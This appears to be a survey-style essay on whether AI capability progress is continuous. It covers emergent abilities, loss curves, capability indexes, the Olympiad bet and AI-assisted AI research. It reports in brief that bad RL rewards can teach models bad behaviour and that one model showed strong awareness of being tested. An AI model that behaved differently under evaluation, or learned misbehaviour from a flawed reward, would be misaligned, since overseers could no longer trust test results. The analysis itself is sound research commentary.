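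A threshold of 2.2 is useful for forecasting only once some model has crossed it, and it does not carry over to models trained on different text. Performance on many tasks is also irregular even when plotted against loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved predictably as loss fell. The other 28 include tasks whose scores were noisy, showed no trend or got worse, so they are not all sudden jumps. Some of the irregularity also depends on the set-up. One commonsense test had an uneven curve in one study and a smooth one in another that used a different number of answer choices.

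More recent methods forecast better by tailoring the smooth metric to the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of a worked solution, weighting some tokens more than others. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones. The paper uses the early part of one model's training run to forecast its scores on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

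However, the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and its advantage comes largely from avoiding large errors. The test used a single model with 7 billion parameters and fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and colleagues have not shown that the method can forecast scores on hard reasoning problems, or on tasks where a model acts as an agent. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise summarises the research as showing that well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

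### Abrupt learning in small transformers

Researchers can train small models hundreds of times and look inside them, which makes it easier to tell whether a sudden change is real. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of them, the loss barely changed over a wide range of compute and then dropped quickly. Loss is a continuous metric, so the scoring rule cannot have caused the drop.

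Before the drop, the models were learning useful intermediate steps. Those learning addition, for example, had begun to keep track of the carried digit. When the researchers erased this information from a trained model, its loss on 16-bit addition rose from less than a billionth to 0.03. The models made gradual progress while the curve was flat, but the researchers found it because they already knew how addition works and what to look for.

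Chance also strongly affects whether a model acquires an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They did this hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the runs split into those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, and the split remained when the researchers measured loss. As the models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose more gradually. Most scaling graphs show one run per size, so an apparent threshold may partly reflect which runs happened to succeed.

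Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They randomised its last layer 80 times, each time retraining it on text that included some MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero and others at or above the chance level of 25 percent. The main difference was whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a real but not very important ability.

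Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed this process during training. They used models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned it at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared at unpredictable points in training, though on average earlier in larger models. When it appeared, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The cause was a change in attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens a transformer draws on. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the change, that copy gained most of the ability.

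These results show that a continuous metric does not smooth every jump. They are weaker evidence about the largest models, which nobody can afford to train hundreds of times. They also fit Branwen's picture of a smooth overall curve made up of many small jumps.

### Sharpness, predictability and importance

The dispute conflates three claims: that an ability rises sharply with scale, that nobody can predict where the rise will start, and that the rise matters in practice. The word "emergent" adds to the confusion because, as Krakauer and colleagues point out, in complex systems research it means that a new and simpler description of a system has become possible, which need not happen abruptly.

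Continuous takeoff is a claim about the size of the steps in AI progress, so a sharp rise in an ability counts against it only if the ability is important. A model could suddenly learn to unscramble words without much consequence. Predictability is a separate matter, though it affects how well people can prepare. AI could pass through every intermediate level at a time nobody expected, and people could correctly forecast a jump.

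Schaeffer and colleagues weaken the claim that what models produce improves sharply, but what people can do with that output may still improve sharply. Their formula, like Yudkowsky's reactor example, raises a number close to 1 to a high power, so it illustrates his point that a smooth cause can have a steep effect. Unlike a chain reaction, though, a success rate stops at 100 percent, and the 22-fold rule limits how fast it can rise. If a model's loss on each step of a task halved every year, its success rate would take about four and a half years to go from 10 to 90 percent, whether the task had ten steps or ten thousand. A faster rise would require faster progress on the individual steps, as in GPT-3's arithmetic or the tasks that Naidu and colleagues studied.

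How high a success rate must be before it matters also depends on the task. A model that succeeds one time in ten is useless for preparing tax returns, but it is already dangerous if the task is breaking into a computer and the attacker can keep trying.

Finally, nearly all of these graphs plot performance against the logarithm of model size or compute, not against time. Wei defends the logarithmic scale because developers scale up by multiples. For example, PaLM's three sizes were 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. He adds that GPT-3's arithmetic performance still spikes on a linear axis. But neither axis shows how long the rise takes, which depends on how quickly developers scale up. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 percent over a 13-fold increase in compute. A developer quadrupling its compute every year would take almost two years to achieve that increase.

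## Reasoning models, capability indexes and a settled bet (2024–2026)

Until 2024, most of this argument assumed that language models improve mainly by predicting text better. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. To build a reasoning model, developers first train a model to predict text, a stage now called pretraining. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model also works through a long chain of steps before it answers. Neither the RL nor the longer reasoning affects pretraining loss, so ability could now rise while that loss stayed the same.

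In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed loss as a shared measure on which developers could base safety limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's curve and argued against relying on loss alone.

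### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
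| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so Claude's losses can't be compared with GPT's. Among OpenAI's models, better text prediction does not always come with a higher score. GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

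Loss still helps predict a model's ability. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points, as its lower loss would suggest. According to Kaplan, loss tends to set a floor on a model's ability but not a ceiling. In 2020, Finnveden drew straight lines through the scores of GPT-3 models that differed in size but shared a training method, so the lines did not show how a new method would perform at the same loss.

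In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. He studied reasoning models whose perplexity anyone can measure because their parameters are public. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores among all the models he studied, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

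### The loss curves of 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss then began to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the published figures for 13 models. The models were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

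GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. The improvement from o3's 0.902 took about a year and a half, when at the old rate it would have taken more than six years. OpenAI made the improvement over several releases, beginning with GPT-5.3, so it is more a change of slope than a jump.

The size of the change is somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the comparison may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says the test sample is small.

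Anthropic's curve looks different. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. 机器之心 says the curve turns sharply down in 2026, but its figures for released models don't clearly show this. Loss fell by 0.029 over the 14 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, and by 0.007 over the next five months, to Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The monthly rate was no faster in the second period, though much of the earlier fall could have come near the end of the 14 months. Loss fell faster across three unreleased models, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November.

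Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is only about 300 times GPT-3's compute and less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan credits better algorithms for most of the recent growth in ability. Like Chinchilla in 2022, these models reached a lower loss through better training methods.

Progress in loss and progress in ability have each sped up without a comparable change in the other. In 2024, ability improved faster while OpenAI's loss barely moved. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before, but METR found no acceleration of comparable size in ECI scores, according to 机器之心.

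Branwen had asked in 2021 which abilities would appear at which point on the curve, and Pachocki's figures allow only a partial answer. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he places groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November, so at the recent rate the company would enter that range in two or three months. But he does not name the abilities in his forecast, and the mathematical results came before anyone had publicly tied them to a loss. Yudkowsky responded to the graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

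### Why Kaplan opposes a limit based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain levels of loss until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. Loss suits this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number, it does not saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before RL begins.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it misses gains from RL, so a cap based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. Another is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of training. Customers don't pay for low loss, whereas a company that made its finished model look weak on benchmarks would usually have to sell a worse product.

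His remaining worry is that capping pretraining would push companies towards heavier RL on smaller models, which he thinks is riskier because a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. Among four recent Claude models, the ones with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's automated alignment tests, though Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2, which did best, also showed the most awareness of being tested.

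### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

If loss cannot measure the change that reasoning models brought, a capability index might. Epoch AI builds the ECI by assuming that model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* follows the formula

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the available scores together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

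Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index built from the programming benchmark WeirdML, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They scored each curve mainly on how well it predicted the following six months.

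Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for the ECI, the mathematics index and the time horizon. Reasoning models started with a jump to a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not targeted, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

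Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data do not establish that there was a jump. The two-line fit also relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known that a second kind of model was coming. The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where RL works best because computers can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

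In a later estimate by Epoch AI, the scores of the best reasoning models have risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The estimated date of the acceleration depends on the method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had dated a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

The industry-wide line also hides differences between companies. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, which then held most of the records. Anthropic's slope did not steepen until late 2025, when it roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, but the industry's best score sped up only in 2024 and then rose steadily, with Anthropic later taking the lead from OpenAI.

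### Single releases in months of progress

The AI Impacts measure, which converts an advance into the time it would have taken at the earlier rate, can be applied to individual models. The table's figures for o1 and Fable 5.2 come from straight lines fitted to Epoch AI's scores. Those for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, which describes the company's tests of that model, and use Anthropic's version of the index.

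| Model | Earlier trend | Points above it | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | Non-reasoning models, about 6 a year | 8 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6, 13.6 a year | 5.8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | The same | 1.0 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (as scored in November 2026) | Reasoning models up to June 2026, 14 a year | 6 | 5 |

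Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. The previous record was 169, and the trend had reached about 168 by then. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

All of these leads are far shorter than the ten years that AI Impacts required to record a discontinuity. A five-month lead is also close to the limit of what Epoch can measure. Its 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than five months of progress.

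Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. Its lead could mark the start of a steeper line or a single step up, and the data then available could not show which. When Anthropic fitted a steeper line starting from Opus 4.5, its slope was 1.86 times the old one. Starting one model later, from Opus 4.6, raised that to 4.28 times. The company said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, was almost on the old line, but it was weaker than Mythos Preview and so was weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

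For people outside Anthropic who knew only the public models, the step was smaller and looked like ordinary progress. Claude Fable 5, which the company released two months later, has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview (0.250) and lies within a point of the trend on Epoch's public index.

### Whether the scale has equal units

All these calculations assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but going from 130 to 140 on the ECI may not be as big an improvement as going from 150 to 160.

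The units of the ECI come from the S-shaped curve in its formula. With the usual curve, compared with a model that scores 27 percent on a benchmark, one that scores 50 percent is one unit better and one that scores 88 percent is three units better. Other curves can fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Epoch also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Lewis argues that without this assumption, the scores show only which models are better, not by how much.

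He applies the same criticism to METR's time horizon, which rises roughly exponentially with a model's total score on METR's tasks. If every additional hour counted equally, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic axis, the same step looks much smaller. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

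Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that the choice of metric can create or remove a jump on a single task, and Lewis extends the problem to general ability. He adds that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. The 2024 acceleration appears in both the ECI and the time horizon, but the two might share a bias, in which case their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

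His objection mostly doesn't affect the order of the models, since a better model will usually score higher on any reasonable scale. We can therefore still measure how long a model keeps its lead. GPT-4.5 was the first non-reasoning model to overtake o1-mini on Epoch's index, five and a half months later, and stretching the scale doesn't change that. But such leads depend on when companies choose to release their models. Lewis imagines a company that holds back a very strong model and releases a hundred small upgrades on the way to it, which would look like a burst of progress in the rankings.

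### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 contest, a question that could be settled without a capability index. Christiano recorded the terms in a 2022 LessWrong post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability below 8 percent. Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or higher, and specified that he meant the technical ability, whether or not the system was public.

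In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results. Each company's system solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Yudkowsky won the bet. He had thought the outcome twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result should double an observer's odds on his judgment relative to Christiano's. Christiano had described this in advance as one bit of credit.

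Christiano had also written that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from about 30 to about 50 percent, because a loss would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on slow, smooth scaling. Yet he thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields that attract heavy investment. Few people were working on theorem proving in 2022, it had little economic value, and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. His forecast was mostly an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

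Before AI systems reached gold level, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver in 2024, one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. The bet was about the date of gold, and an early date is compatible with a series of small steps.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the contest revealed little even about mathematical ability. In *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* (2025), he argued that five of the problems were comparatively easy and the sixth was extremely hard, so one would expect systems across a wide range of ability to solve the first five and fail the last.

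### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff relies on AI's share of AI research growing gradually until it overtakes the human share. A loss curve cannot test this, because loss falls the same way whether people or AI systems found the improvement.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that human researchers had made the advances behind the gains it could identify, without significant help from AI. In an informal poll, 130 staff members estimated that the model made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimated that this sped up overall progress less than twofold, partly because research also needs compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* later estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under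 1 percent in February. That estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't measure how much faster the work went.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential evidence from inside the company. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

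nostalgebraist questions whether the break in Anthropic's trend reflects help from AI at all. OpenAI's slope also roughly doubled, in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale RL a year later. If so, its scores should settle onto a new straight line, whereas growing help from AI should keep making the line steeper. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November 2026, more than the 7.5 that its released models gained between June and September, from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5, but three models over three months are too few to tell.
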